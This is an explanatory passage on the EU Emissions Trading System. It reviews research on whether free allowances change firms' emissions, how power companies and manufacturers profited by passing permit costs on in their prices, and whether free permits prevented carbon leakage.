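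A larger change came in 2013, when power companies in most of the EU lost their free allowances for electricity. Ten countries, mostly poorer states in central and eastern Europe, could keep giving some away in exchange for investment in modernisation, and eight did. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compared companies that lost their allowances with companies in those eight countries and concluded that the independence property held for the power sector overall.

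Zaklan's (2021) conference version of *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* compares 304 companies that lost free allowances with 81 that kept some, from 2009 to 2017. Without adjustment, emissions fell by roughly 10 to 14% more among the companies that lost them. But the groups had differed before 2013, so Zaklan matched each company with one whose earlier emissions were similar. The gap then shrank to about 6 to 8% and was no longer statistically significant. The larger companies mostly bought the allowances they no longer got free, as the theory predicts.

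In the preferred estimate, however, the smallest quarter of companies cut their emissions by about 19% and did not buy significantly more allowances. Zaklan suggested that trading costs or a reluctance to buy could explain this. These companies produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so even if the finding is right, it hardly affects the scheme's overall cost.

Zaklan's result for small companies may not be right, however. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced Zaklan's results and then varied the assumptions. Zaklan had counted companies as small below about 41,000 tonnes a year if they lost allowances, and below about 215,000 if they kept them. With a single cutoff of about 55,000 tonnes, the estimated effect on small companies changed sign and was not significant. The effect also lost significance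 when they moved Zaklan's cutoff from the lowest 25% of companies to the lowest 20% or 30%.

For the sector overall, Coiffard and colleagues agreed that the data do not reject independence, but stressed that the estimates are imprecise. In Zaklan's preferred matched comparison, the 95% range runs from about a 17% fall in emissions to about an 8% rise. An effect of 10% would matter a lot to a power company, and this test could easily miss it. Allowances also cost less than €10 a tonne throughout 2013–17, so companies had relatively little money at stake.

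Coiffard and colleagues found a more puzzling result when they sorted companies by the free allowances they actually received instead of by country. Only about a fifth of the companies in Zaklan's first group got none after 2012, because many still received some for producing heat. Under most of the new definitions, companies that had lost more of their free allowances later emitted more than the others. This is the opposite of what Zaklan's estimates suggest, and the replicators had no theoretical explanation for it.

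Some of this may be an artefact. If a company's emissions rise while its free allowances stay the same, the allowances cover a smaller share of its emissions, so it is more likely to end up in the group that "lost" them. But the replicators got a similar result when they measured only the fall in the number of allowances, so the artefact can't explain all of it.

### Manufacturers who lost free allowances

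Recent research on manufacturers fits the independence property less well. Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer (2025), in *From Free to Fee*, studied a reform that reduced free allocation for some industries from 2021. The EU's formula for a factory's free allowances is:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × cap adjustment × leakage factor

The leakage factor is 1 for industries that the EU considers at risk of moving abroad and 0.3 for the rest. A steelworks that made 200,000 tonnes a year, with a benchmark of 1.8 allowances per tonne and a cap adjustment of 0.9, would receive 324,000 allowances if its industry were on the at-risk list and 97,200 if it were not. Free allowances fell from an average of 111% of emissions in 2020 to 54% in 2021 for firms in the sample that came off the list, and from 117% to 89% for those that stayed on.

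Alder and colleagues found that firms coming off the list reduced their emissions by more than 10% compared with the others, with similar falls in turnover, employment and total assets. If emissions and output fell by about the same proportion, these firms mainly shrank and did not become much cleaner. As long as the cap is fixed, their lower emissions would not reduce the EU's total, because other firms can use the allowances.

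In *Mitigation versus Competitiveness*, however, Köveker and Sogalla (2025) found that German manufacturers that lost free allowances in a reform of the allocation rules emitted less per unit of output, apparently by using energy more efficiently. They found no statistically significant effect on the firms' sales, employment, investment or exports. In *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, Marchioro found that French industrial plants facing stricter cuts in free allocation reduced their emissions more than others, but part of the fall came from plants that closed.

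These results differ on how firms responded, but all suggest that free allowances affected manufacturers' emissions. One possible reason is that manufacturers' allowances were never a pure lump sum. They depend on output in a reference period, and since 2021 the EU has also adjusted them when a plant's output changes by more than 15%. A firm that expects its future allowances to follow its output has a reason to produce more, and that reason weakens when the leakage factor drops to 0.3. Credit limits and managers' habits could also contribute.

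The two groups of firms might also have diverged anyway. In Alder and colleagues' sample, firms that came off the list had on average nearly five times the turnover and seven times the employees of those that stayed on. The pandemic and the energy crisis of 2021–22 fell within the study period and may have affected the two groups differently. Alder and colleagues repeated the analysis with adjustments for pharmaceuticals, weapons and shipbuilding, but those are only a few of the industries that the shocks affected. The evidence against independence among manufacturers is therefore suggestive, but it is weaker than the evidence from RECLAIM that allocations did not affect short-run emissions, because manufacturers were not assigned to the two groups at random.

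### Investment, entry and markets with few traders

In RECLAIM's first ten years, most firms met the cap by changing fuels, maintenance or production, and few made large investments in pollution controls. Fowlie and Perloff acknowledge that they can't tell whether expected allocations influenced long-run decisions. A power station may run for 40 years, but Zaklan's data end five years after the change in allocation. A company might keep running an existing plant as before but decide not to replace it.

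The choice of sample also hides entry and closure. Both Zaklan and Alder et al. followed only firms present in every year of their data, which leaves out any that opened or closed in between. Fowlie and Perloff included only facilities that had received permits at the start of RECLAIM. Marchioro's finding on French plants suggests that closures can account for a real part of the response, so leaving them out could make the allocation look less important than it was.

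All these markets also had hundreds of participants, though a few large ones could sometimes move prices. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence that some electricity generators used purchases of RECLAIM permits to push up California's power prices in 2000 and 2001. For this reason they left all 27 generators out of their main analysis, although including them did not change the result. A market in compute permits might have only a handful of large traders, in which case Hahn's model would be more relevant than any of these tests.

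## How did power companies profit from permits they got free?

Power companies received about 60% of the permits in the first phase of the EU ETS, nearly all of them free (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006, *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*). They priced their electricity as if they had bought the permits, so many companies earned more under the cap than they would have without it. Some of the extra profit came from the free permits and some from the higher price of electricity, which also benefits plants that need no permits.

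### How a free permit raises the price of electricity

In a wholesale electricity market, each plant offers power at a price, and the market accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The offer from the last plant accepted, called the marginal plant, sets the price that every running plant gets for that hour. If competition is strong, each plant offers its power at its running cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh).

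Suppose a coal plant burns €25 of coal and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. It got all its permits free, and permits trade at €20 a tonne. Before the scheme, it would run whenever the electricity price was above €25. If it runs now at a price of €30, it earns €5 more than its fuel cost but uses up permits it could have sold for €18. The owner makes more money by leaving the plant idle and selling the permits, unless electricity sells for at least €43.

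For each MWh, a gas plant spends €45 on fuel and emits 0.4 tonnes. The permits for those emissions are worth €8, so the plant's offer rises from €45 to €53. A nuclear plant emits nothing, so its offer stays the same.

On a winter evening, when the market needs all three plants, the gas plant sets the price, which rises by €8. At night, when nuclear and coal are enough, the coal plant sets the price, which rises by €18. Prices would rise by the same amounts if the permits were auctioned, because the opportunity cost of using a permit is the same.

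### Which plants gain

The table shows how the scheme changes each plant's profit per MWh. "Free" means that the plant's free permits cover all its emissions.

| Plant | Gas sets the price (up €8): auction | Gas sets the price: free | Coal sets the price (up €18): auction | Coal sets the price: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | −€10 | +€8 | €0 | +€18 |
| Gas | €0 | +€8 | +€10 | +€18 |
| Nuclear | +€8 | +€8 | +€18 | +€18 |

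With free permits, every plant gains the full rise in the electricity price because it pays nothing for permits. Under an auction, a plant gains only if it emits less per MWh than the plant that sets the price. Free allocation is worth €18 per MWh to the coal plant, €8 to the gas plant and nothing to the nuclear plant, whichever plant sets the price.

At the fuel costs above, the gas plant would normally be idle when coal sets the price. The €10 gain applies to a gas plant that has to run anyway, perhaps because it also supplies heat, or to one whose fuel is cheap enough to undercut coal.

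The nuclear plant still gains when permits are auctioned, and its gain has grown with the permit price. Power companies in most of the EU have had to buy their permits since 2013. The EU permit price was about €80 a tonne in 2025, according to *A Market Design Proposal for Decoupling Carbon and Electricity Prices* (Finster, Kasberger and Rütten, 2026). At that price, permits add about €29 to the cost of a MWh from an efficient gas plant. When such a plant sets the electricity price, a nuclear station or wind farm that sells at the market price earns up to €29 more per MWh.

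Finster and colleagues propose to return some of this money to consumers. Whenever the wholesale price exceeded a threshold such as €100, plants that burn no fossil fuel would receive about €28 less per MWh than the market price. They estimate that this would have cut 2025 electricity spending by about 8.5% in Austria and 4.7% in Germany, assuming nobody changed their behaviour in response.

Whether all of this gain is a windfall is debatable. A higher electricity price encourages investors to build wind farms, which is one purpose of a carbon price. But the owner of a nuclear station built decades earlier gets the same higher price without building anything.

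### When the price rises by less than the permit cost

The example assumes that the marginal plant adds the full value of its permits to its offer and remains the marginal plant, which is often not the case. Suppose coal costs €30 per MWh and gas €36, and the market needs both plants. Before the scheme, gas sets the price at €36. Once permits cost €20 a tonne, gas costs €44 and coal €48, so coal sets the price at €48. The price rises by €12, only two-thirds of the coal plant's permit cost of €18. If the plants had to buy their permits at auction, the coal plant would earn €6 less per MWh than before the scheme, and the gas plant €4 more.

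Customers can also hold the price down by using less electricity, so that the market no longer needs its most expensive plant. In the short run, households hardly respond to the wholesale price, but some large factories do.

Companies may also add less than the full permit value to their prices, for example because they expect that emitting more this year will get them more free permits later, through updating. Sijm and colleagues mention that companies might hold back too for fear that the government would step in if their profits looked excessive.

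### Evidence from electricity prices

Sijm and colleagues estimated pass-through in Germany and the Netherlands during 2005, the scheme's first year. They subtracted the cost of fuel from the price of electricity for delivery in the following year, then measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of permits. Their estimates range from 60% to 117% in Germany and from 64% to 81% in the Netherlands.

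The method is weak, because anything else that pushed up electricity prices in 2005 could look like pass-through. The 117% estimate for German peak hours assumes that coal set the price, but gas prices rose sharply that year and probably explain part of it. The estimates also depend heavily on the period. For Dutch peak hours, the estimate was 38% for January to July but 78% for the whole year. Traders may have needed time to learn to price in permits, though rising gas prices and scarce generating capacity could also explain the difference.

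As a check, Sijm and colleagues compared German prices for immediate delivery with prices in the same hour of 2004, before the scheme began. They focused on 3 to 4 p.m., when plant start-up costs and gas prices should distort the comparison least. After January 2005, the increase over 2004 closely followed a coal plant's permit cost, which suggests that power companies added the full permit cost to their prices.

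Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, studied the offers of individual Spanish power plants and found that companies passed on almost all of their emissions costs. According to Finster and colleagues' summary, each extra euro of emissions cost raised the wholesale price by more than 80 cents on average, and by close to a euro at peak times. The offers also showed that companies treated free permits as a full cost. Companies had little reason to absorb the increase in costs, because demand barely responded to price and their competitors' costs rose at the same time.

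According to a summary of this research from UC3M, a university in Madrid, companies had no net cost and made a windfall equal to 80% of their emissions costs. This is roughly right for a plant that got free permits for all its emissions, but a plant that had to buy some gained less.

German power plants' offers are not public, so Hintermann (2016), in *Pass-through of CO2 emission costs to hourly electricity prices in Germany*, worked out which plant probably set the price in each hour. He subtracted the output of nuclear, wind and other plants that run regardless of price from total demand, then added fossil-fuel plants, cheapest first, until they met the remaining demand. This gave him the price-setting plant's permit cost, which earlier studies had mostly had to assume.

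A model like this sometimes misidentifies the marginal plant, and the electricity price can affect which plant is marginal. Hintermann therefore used only the variation in plants' costs that came from changes in fuel and permit prices, which a windless day in Germany should not affect. He found that pass-through was complete or nearly complete, with a confidence interval of 81% to 111%. Pass-through was above 100% when demand was high and below 100% when demand was low.

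The Spanish research found a similar pattern, with about 110% at peak times and 60% at others. One explanation is that shutting a plant down overnight and restarting it in the morning is expensive, and higher permit prices make the restart more expensive. The owner may accept a low price at night to keep the plant running, then recover the loss during the day.

Electricity prices may also have been slower to fall than to rise. In *First Evidence of Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through of EU Emissions Allowances*, Zachmann and von Hirschhausen found that German electricity prices responded more strongly to rises in permit prices than to falls.

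### What investors thought

If high permit prices were good for power companies, a sudden fall should have hurt their shares. Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2013), in *Profiting from Regulation*, tested this using the April 2006 fall in permit prices. They examined the daily returns of 552 European stocks and found that shares fell in industries that emit a lot of carbon or use a lot of electricity, even though the cost of complying with the scheme had dropped.

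In the 2011 version of the paper, Bushnell and colleagues measured each company's return over three days, adjusted for movements in the wider stock market. Fortum, British Energy and Électricité de France, which relied heavily on nuclear or hydroelectric power, were among the electricity companies with the largest falls. Drax and RWE, which burned a lot of coal, fell less. National Grid, which ran a network and did not sell electricity, hardly moved.

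The worked example explains most of this. Cheaper permits lower the price of electricity, which reduces a nuclear company's revenue but not its costs, since it needs no permits. A coal company that got all its permits free would lose just as much per MWh. But most power companies had to buy some permits, and investors may have expected them to buy more in future, so cheaper permits also saved coal companies money.

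Share prices reflect investors' beliefs rather than companies' actual earnings, and many European power companies had no publicly traded shares. An earlier study by Veith and colleagues used share prices from all of phase 1 and found no significant response among clean producers outside the scheme. Bushnell and colleagues argue that a short, sharp fall makes it easier to separate the effect of permits from other news, but using one also makes their result depend on three days of trading.

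### How much money was involved

Sijm and colleagues used a model of the power market in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to estimate how much power companies gained in a typical year. They assumed that permits cost €20 a tonne and that companies got free permits for 90% of their emissions.

| Scenario | Gain from higher prices | Gain from free permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition, demand does not respond to price | €5.9 billion | €7.7 billion | €13.6 billion |
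| Strong competition, demand responds | €1.7 billion | €6.3 billion | €8.0 billion |
| Large companies hold back output, demand responds slightly | −€0.1 billion | €6.0 billion | €5.9 billion |
| Large companies hold back output, demand responds more | −€0.5 billion | €5.3 billion | €4.8 billion |

The gain from free permits is fairly stable, but the gain from higher prices depends heavily on the assumptions. The gain from higher prices disappears in the last two rows partly because the model uses a straight-line demand curve, which makes large companies absorb some of the cost. With a different curve, they could pass on more than the full cost. The model also ignores the construction of new plants, which would limit price increases in the long run.

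Companies fared very differently. In the scenario with strong competition and unresponsive demand, one company gained €2.2 billion from higher prices and €0.2 billion from free permits. Another lost €69 million from the price effect but received €1.4 billion in free permits.

Companies collected these profits gradually. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the four largest power companies in the Netherlands made a windfall of only €19 million in 2005. It assumed they had sold 90% of that year's electricity in 2003 and 2004, when permit prices were low, and had then bought extra permits at 2005 prices. Official emissions figures later showed that the companies had not been short of permits, which raised the estimate by at least €50 million. For a typical later year, Sijm and colleagues estimated the Dutch power sector's windfall at €300–600 million.

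A much-quoted forecast for phase 2 came from the consultancy Point Carbon. The environmental group WWF commissioned it while the EU was considering a proposal to auction all power companies' permits from 2013. Point Carbon's *EU ETS Phase II* (2008) put the windfall in Britain, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland at €23–71 billion over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Its formula was:

windfall = extra revenue from higher electricity prices − cost of permits the plants must buy

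For example, Point Carbon expected German power plants to emit 338 million tonnes a year and receive 230 million free permits. At €21 a permit, buying the other 108 million each year would cost them about €11 billion over five years. Their extra revenue would be roughly €25–34 billion, leaving a windfall of €14–22 billion. The free permits were worth about €24 billion, so on these figures the plants would have lost money if they had had to buy all their permits.

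The total varies widely because Point Carbon used two permit prices and several pass-through rates. At €21 a tonne, then the market price for future delivery, the total is €23–47 billion. At €32, which Point Carbon calculated as the price at which gas plants would become competitive with coal, it is €35–71 billion. Point Carbon used pass-through rates of 75–100% for Britain, Germany and Spain, 45–65% for Poland, and 0–75% for Italy, where historical prices showed no clear effect of permit costs.

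The upper end now looks much too high, because after the 2008 recession permits traded below €21 for most of the period. The estimate is proportional to the permit price, so an average price of €14 with the other assumptions unchanged would give about €15–31 billion. Lower emissions would also have left companies with fewer permits to buy, which would raise the windfall somewhat.

In another respect the forecast was low, because it counted only plants that emit CO2. If Germany's extra revenue is divided in proportion to output, its nuclear, hydroelectric and wind plants would have earned roughly another €9–12 billion at €21 a tonne. Point Carbon also measured only wholesale profits. Where governments controlled household prices, as in Poland, a company that both generated and sold electricity might have been unable to collect the full amount from its customers.

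### Were the companies doing anything wrong?

German power companies faced public criticism in September 2005 for charging customers for permits they had received free. According to Sijm and colleagues, the companies seem to have been more cautious about doing so for a while, but their managers then publicly defended the practice as normal profit-seeking.

The companies had a good argument for counting the value of their free permits. In the earlier example, where the fuel for one MWh costs €30 with coal and €36 with gas, switching to gas costs €6 more but saves half a tonne of CO2, which works out at €12 a tonne. If companies ignored the value of their permits, they would run the coal plant first, and the cap would force someone else to make the cut, perhaps at €20 a tonne. Point Carbon took the same view in its report for WWF, which blamed the windfalls on the political decision to give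 permits away, not on improper conduct by the companies.

This argument justifies including the permit price in the price of electricity, but it doesn't justify giving companies the permits. An auction would lead to the same use of coal and gas plants, and the public would receive the money.

The cost of permits does not justify every increase in electricity prices. If electricity already sells for well above the running cost of the marginal plant, more expensive permits do not necessarily raise its price, and an increase may be a sign of market power. German electricity prices kept rising in late 2005 after the cost of permits had levelled off. Sijm and colleagues listed market power as one possible reason, along with scarce generating capacity and expensive gas, but did not test these explanations.

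### How few free permits would have been enough

A government can compensate companies for the cost of a cap by giving them just enough free permits to keep their profits unchanged, which economists call a profit-neutral allocation. Using a model of the US economy, Bovenberg and Goulder (2001) found in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* that refunding all of companies' carbon costs would leave them much better off than with no policy, because consumers pay most of the cost through higher prices. Bushnell and colleagues cite several later simulations in which, as in the estimates Dinan reviewed, many industries would need less than a fifth of their permits free to keep their profits unchanged.

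Hepburn, Quah and Ritz (2012), in *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations*, derived a simple upper limit for industries with only a few competitors:

free permits needed ≤ H × emissions before the scheme

H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If five companies each have 20% of the market, H is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, so permits for at most 20% of past emissions would preserve the industry's total profit. If the cap is 20% below past emissions, those permits are at most 25% of the total issued. With an H of 0.4, the share would be at most 50%.

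The limit is low because the scheme raises every competitor's costs. They all produce less and their product's price rises, which moves the industry closer to what a cartel would choose. A monopolist already charges the most profitable price and gains nothing this way, so it needs free permits for almost all its past emissions when the permit price is low.

The proof assumes that companies with lower running costs do not tend to emit more per unit. Power stations often break this rule, since coal has frequently been cheaper to burn than gas. Hepburn and colleagues found that the allocation could stay low in the British cement industry even when they departed a good deal from their assumptions, but for a coal plant it is better to do the sum directly:

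free share needed = (permit cost − rise in electricity price) / permit cost

In the example, permits cost the coal plant €18 per MWh. The answer then depends on how often coal sets the price. Point Carbon expected coal to do so 35% of the time in Britain and 75% in Germany, with gas setting it in the remaining hours. For a coal plant that runs all the time, with full pass-through, the results are:

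| Plant that sets the price | Average price rise | Coal plant's loss under an auction | Free share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gas | €8.00 | €10.00 | 56% |
| Coal 35%, gas 65% (Britain) | €11.50 | €6.50 | 36% |
| Coal 75%, gas 25% (Germany) | €15.50 | €2.50 | 14% |
| Always coal | €18.00 | €0 | 0% |

If companies passed on only 80% of the cost, the figure would rise to 49% for Britain and 31% for Germany. Both are still far below the 90% that Sijm and colleagues assumed in their model.

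A power sector as a whole needs fewer free permits to break even than its coal plants do, because other plants gain from the higher electricity price. A 2005 report for the British government by IPA Energy Consulting estimated that Britain's power companies would have broken even with 45 million free permits a year, enough to cover 29% of their emissions. They received 134 million. In the four-country model, the sector needed no free permits under strong competition, and permits for about 1% or 9% of its emissions when large companies held back output.

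An allocation that protects the sector's total profit still leaves some companies worse off. STEAG, a German company that generated all its electricity from coal, would have lost money if it had been required to buy its permits, while companies with many nuclear plants would have gained. The government can give STEAG extra permits to make up for its loss, but it can't recover the nuclear companies' gains by cutting their allocation, because nuclear plants receive no permits.

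## Did manufacturers profit too, and did free permits keep them from moving abroad?

Steelworks, refineries and cement plants kept most of their free permits after 2013, when most EU power companies lost theirs. Governments feared carbon leakage, meaning that production and its emissions would move abroad. If manufacturers could pass on the permit cost without losing customers, they had little need of this protection, and the free permits gave them a windfall.

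### Three sources of gain

*Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) estimates that 15 high-emitting industries in 19 European countries gained a total of €31–51 billion from the scheme, in 2019 prices. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft produced the study for Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that opposes free allocation.

Some of this profit came from surplus allowances. Over the 12 years, the industries received 6,627 million free allowances and emitted 6,590 million tonnes, so the overall surplus was tiny. But they had most of their spare allowances before 2013, when the price was usually higher, and ran short afterwards. If they sold and bought at each year's average price, they had made more than €8 billion by 2012 and still had €1.6 billion of it in 2019. The baseline also helped them, as it had in Los Angeles. For the period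 from 2013, firms could choose between two sets of years for measuring their past output, and most chose the years before the financial crisis.

Companies could also use international credits in place of some allowances. Each credit represented a tonne of emissions avoided by a project outside the scheme, often in a developing country, and cost much less than an allowance. A firm that bought a credit for €1 and sold the allowance it no longer needed for €6 made €5 without changing its own emissions. De Bruyn and colleagues estimated this gain at €3 billion. About three-quarters of that estimate assumes that companies used their full entitlement to credits after 2012, which is close to the use the Commission later reported.

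The rest, €26–46 billion, came from higher product prices.

| Industry | Surplus or shortage of allowances | Cheap credits | Higher product prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | −€0.7 billion | €0.9 billion | €11.7–16.0 billion | €11.9–16.1 billion |
| Refineries | −€1.8 billion | €0.6 billion | €7.1–12.5 billion | €5.9–11.3 billion |
| Cement | €3.1 billion | €0.6 billion | €3.4–6.6 billion | €7.1–10.3 billion |
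| Petrochemicals | €0.6 billion | €0.3 billion | €1.3–4.0 billion | €2.3–4.9 billion |
| All 15 industries | €1.6 billion | €3.0 billion | €26.3–46.1 billion | €30.9–50.7 billion |

Without the gain from higher prices, the total falls to €4.6 billion. Cement companies would still have made €3.7 billion, but steelmakers only about €0.1 billion. Almost all of the estimate for steel therefore depends on how much of the permit cost steelmakers passed on to customers.

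### How much did manufacturers pass on?

The calculation itself is simple:

gain from higher prices = pass-through rate × emissions × permit price

Suppose a steelworks emits a million tonnes and a permit for each tonne costs €20. If it passes 55% of the permit price on to customers, they pay an extra €11 million, and at 75% they pay an extra €15 million. If free permits cover 95% of its emissions, the steelworks spends €1 million on permits for the rest.

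De Bruyn and colleagues used pass-through rates of 55% and 75% for steel, 40% and 70% for refineries, and 20% and 39% for cement. They took these rates mainly from earlier research, and knew of no new estimates for manufacturers since a 2015 study by CE Delft and the Öko-Institut, a German research institute. That study tried to explain each product's price using the cost of its inputs and the price of permits. If steel prices rose with permit prices after allowing for ore, energy and wages, the researchers counted the increase as pass-through.

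Pass-through is much harder to estimate for steel than for electricity because permits made up a very small part of the price of steel. A small error in the estimated effect of ore prices can therefore produce a large error in the estimated effect of permits. EUROFER, the European steel industry's association, hired the consultancy NERA to examine the 2015 study. NERA's *Can the steel industry pass through carbon costs without losing market shares?* (2016) showed that changing a single parameter moved the estimates for steel from 26% to 419%. The 2015 study had also used the costs of a hypothetical Japanese steelworks in March 2015 to convert its results into a pass-through rate, although its other data were European and covered 2008–14.

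EUROFER (2016) called the resulting profit claims absurd at a time of rising imports, falling prices and job losses. Falling prices do not disprove pass-through, since steel might have been cheaper still without the scheme. But a worldwide glut of steel makes it harder for European producers to add any cost to their prices. EUROFER also objected that the surplus allowances came mainly from the slump, when demand fell by 25%, and that CE Delft had ignored the higher electricity bills that the scheme caused. Its objection that companies had bought the credits lawfully is true but weaker, because it doesn't affect how much they gained.

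EUROFER and NERA's main objection was that a steelmaker who raises prices loses customers to importers. In 2021, De Bruyn and colleagues accepted this and subtracted an estimate of the lost profit, which reduced the gain from higher prices by only about 7% overall and 5% for steel. They based the estimate on American data on how readily buyers switch to imports. By the figure they used for steel, a 1% rise in the European price relative to imports lowers the ratio of European to imported sales by about 1%. NERA regarded foreign and European steel as almost perfect substitutes, in which case the loss would be far larger. De Bruyn and colleagues also left out electricity costs again, along with the compensation that some governments paid for them.

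The gains from surplus allowances and credits are therefore fairly well established. Manufacturers probably also passed some permit costs on to customers, because a firm short of permits has to buy more whenever it expands, and an inefficient plant that buys many permits may set the market price for its product. But the evidence is too weak to say whether steelmakers gained €12 billion this way or very little.

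Public debate has often left out these doubts. Carbon Market Watch's *Europe's industry polluters make €50 billion in carbon market windfall profits* (2021) put the top of the range in its headline. The group's accompanying briefing, *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), added that free permits leave companies with no incentive to cut emissions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate the group was publicising, because companies that treat free permits as a cost when they set prices also have a reason to emit less.

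### Asking managers whether they would leave

Even if manufacturers made a windfall, free permits might have been worth their cost if they kept factories in Europe. Martin, Muûls and colleagues tested this in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (2013; published in the American Economic Review in 2014). In late 2009 their team telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries, including 446 firms in the EU ETS, and asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to outsource production or close the site if it got no free permits.

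They scored each answer from 1, for no harm, to 5, for complete closure. A score of 3 meant losing at least 10% of production or jobs. Firms in the EU ETS averaged 2.1. Glass, steel, cement and fuel producers were among the most worried, but no industry's average firm expected to close and leave Europe.

Managers have a reason to exaggerate, so the interviewers scored their answers without telling them. The scores also fit other evidence. They were higher at firms with more competitors outside the EU, and lower at firms whose managers said they could pass on their costs.

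The interviewers then asked how the answer would change if the firm got free permits for 80% of its emissions. The change shows how much free permits would reduce the firm's chance of leaving, which may be very little even for a firm that is likely to leave. Suppose one firm has a 55% chance of leaving with or without free permits, while permits would cut another's chance from 10% to 1%. If the firms are the same size, the government should give the permits to the second.

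Martin and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities, such as 1% for a score of 1, 10% for a 3 and 99% for a 5. They calculated that the rules for 2013 onwards put 6.9% of jobs and 22.8% of emissions at risk of moving. The government could have cut the risk to jobs to 2.9%, or the risk to emissions to 13.2%, by giving the same number of free permits to the firms where they would lower that risk most.

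They also estimated how few free permits would have been enough. The EU's rules gave the firms in the sample free permits for 52% of their emissions. Distributed in the best way, permits for only 1.6% of emissions would have kept the risk to jobs at the same level, and permits for 13% would have kept the risk of emissions moving abroad at the same level. Allowing for sampling error, these figures could be as high as 7% and 22%. The estimates are low because most managers said free permits would make no difference to their decision about moving abroad.

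No government could copy this allocation exactly, because firms would change their answers once permits depended on them. Martin and colleagues therefore tried a rule based only on past emissions and number of employees. It cut the risk to jobs from 6.9% to 4.6%, but raised the share of emissions at risk by about four percentage points. A government that wants to save jobs should distribute permits differently from one that wants to prevent leakage.

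The exact percentages depend on how the researchers converted scores into probabilities, and the interviews recorded expectations in a year when permits cost about €13. The study is better evidence that the EU gave permits to the wrong firms than that leakage was never a danger, since nearly a quarter of emissions were at risk even under rules that gave away half the permits.

### Who received protection

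The EU uses an industry's emissions and its trade with other countries to decide whether it is at risk of moving abroad. Martin and colleagues found that managers in industries with high carbon costs were more worried about having to move, but that overall trade made no clear difference. Trade with developing countries such as China was a better guide. Yet most protected industries qualified on trade alone. If the EU had given full protection only to the groups of industries where managers reported a higher risk, it could have raised about €3 billion more a year from auctions at a permit price of €30, or €0.5 billion at €5.

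The European Court of Auditors, the EU's official auditor, accepted in *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) that there were good reasons for free permits but criticised how the EU targeted them. The list of at-risk industries for 2021–30 covered 94% of industrial emissions and treated every industry on it alike. California and Québec, by contrast, sorted industries into high, medium and low risk. The Commission had estimates of how much of their carbon costs different industries could pass on to customers, but did not propose using them to decide who got free permits.

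The auditors also criticised free permits for airlines, which can charge passengers for their carbon costs and face little risk of leakage on flights within Europe. But De Bruyn and colleagues estimated that airlines still lost about €150 million from the scheme, because they had to buy so many of their allowances.

### The search for leakage

Researchers have found little sign that the EU ETS drove manufacturers out of Europe. Martin and colleagues reviewed early studies based on company accounts. Anger and Oberndorfer found no significant link between German firms' surplus permits and their revenue or employment. Abrell, Ndoye and Zachmann studied more than 2,000 European companies from 2005 to 2008 and found a small fall in employment but no significant change in profit margins. Commins and colleagues found lower productivity and profits, but they compared whole industries, so other industry-wide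 shocks could explain the result.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. Carbon Market Watch cites a 2017 study by Naegele and Zaklan that found no leakage in European manufacturing, and a 2020 review by Verde that found no evidence of significant leakage. Colmer and colleagues (2025) found that French manufacturers cut their emissions substantially without becoming less competitive, according to a summary in *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

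Nearly all the manufacturers in these studies had free permits, though. Those that stayed in Europe may have done so because of the permits, or they may never have intended to leave. To find out which, researchers need to compare similar firms with and without free permits, and until recently there were few to compare.

Free permits may also do little to keep manufacturers from moving abroad. By the independence property, a steelmaker with a fixed allocation has as much reason to cut production and leave its customers to importers as one that buys its permits at auction. Free permits keep production in Europe mainly when a firm would lose them by closing or producing less.

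Permits were also cheap for much of the period, averaging less than €8 in every year from 2012 to 2017. By July 2026, Sandbag's *EU steelmaking* (2026) was using a price of €75.36. Sandbag, a Brussels think tank that criticises free allocation, counted 1.265 free permits for each tonne of steel. Losing all of them would have cost a steelmaker about €7 a tonne at the 2016 price, and would cost about €95 at the 2026 price. EUROFER said in 2016 that steelmakers' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation had been around €35 a tonne in recent years. A steelmaker with those earnings could have absorbed a cost of €7 a tonne but not €95, unless it could raise its prices.

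Evidence from manufacturers that did lose free permits is mixed. Those in Alder and colleagues' study shrank, but Köveker and Sogalla found no significant effect on sales or jobs. Even where a firm shrank, its customers may have switched to another European producer rather than one outside Europe.

### Industry since the price rise

Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, while emissions from the energy sector fell by nearly 30%. Bruegel takes this as evidence that generous free allocation failed to make industry cleaner. Free allocation may have contributed to the slower fall, but the two sectors also had different options. A power company could switch from coal to gas or build subsidised wind farms, whereas a steelmaker that wants to replace its blast furnaces needs new equipment and large amounts of clean electricity or hydrogen.

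Since 2026, the EU has also charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Because importers now have carbon costs too, imports can't hold the European price down as much. While free permits shrink only slowly, this weakens the steel industry's best argument against the windfall estimates. Sandbag (2026) argues that steelmakers will recoup their carbon costs several times over in the first few years. By its figures, a steelmaker loses only €4.77 of free allowances per tonne in 2027.

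The German steelmaker Thyssenkrupp replied that the real challenge comes from 2030, when free allocation falls faster. Both claims can be true, because a company can make a windfall in 2027 and still be unable to afford a new plant in the 2030s. In EUROFER's *ETS review* (2026), the association's director general, Axel Eggert, asked where the industry would find enough affordable electricity and hydrogen to decarbonise by the end of 2033.

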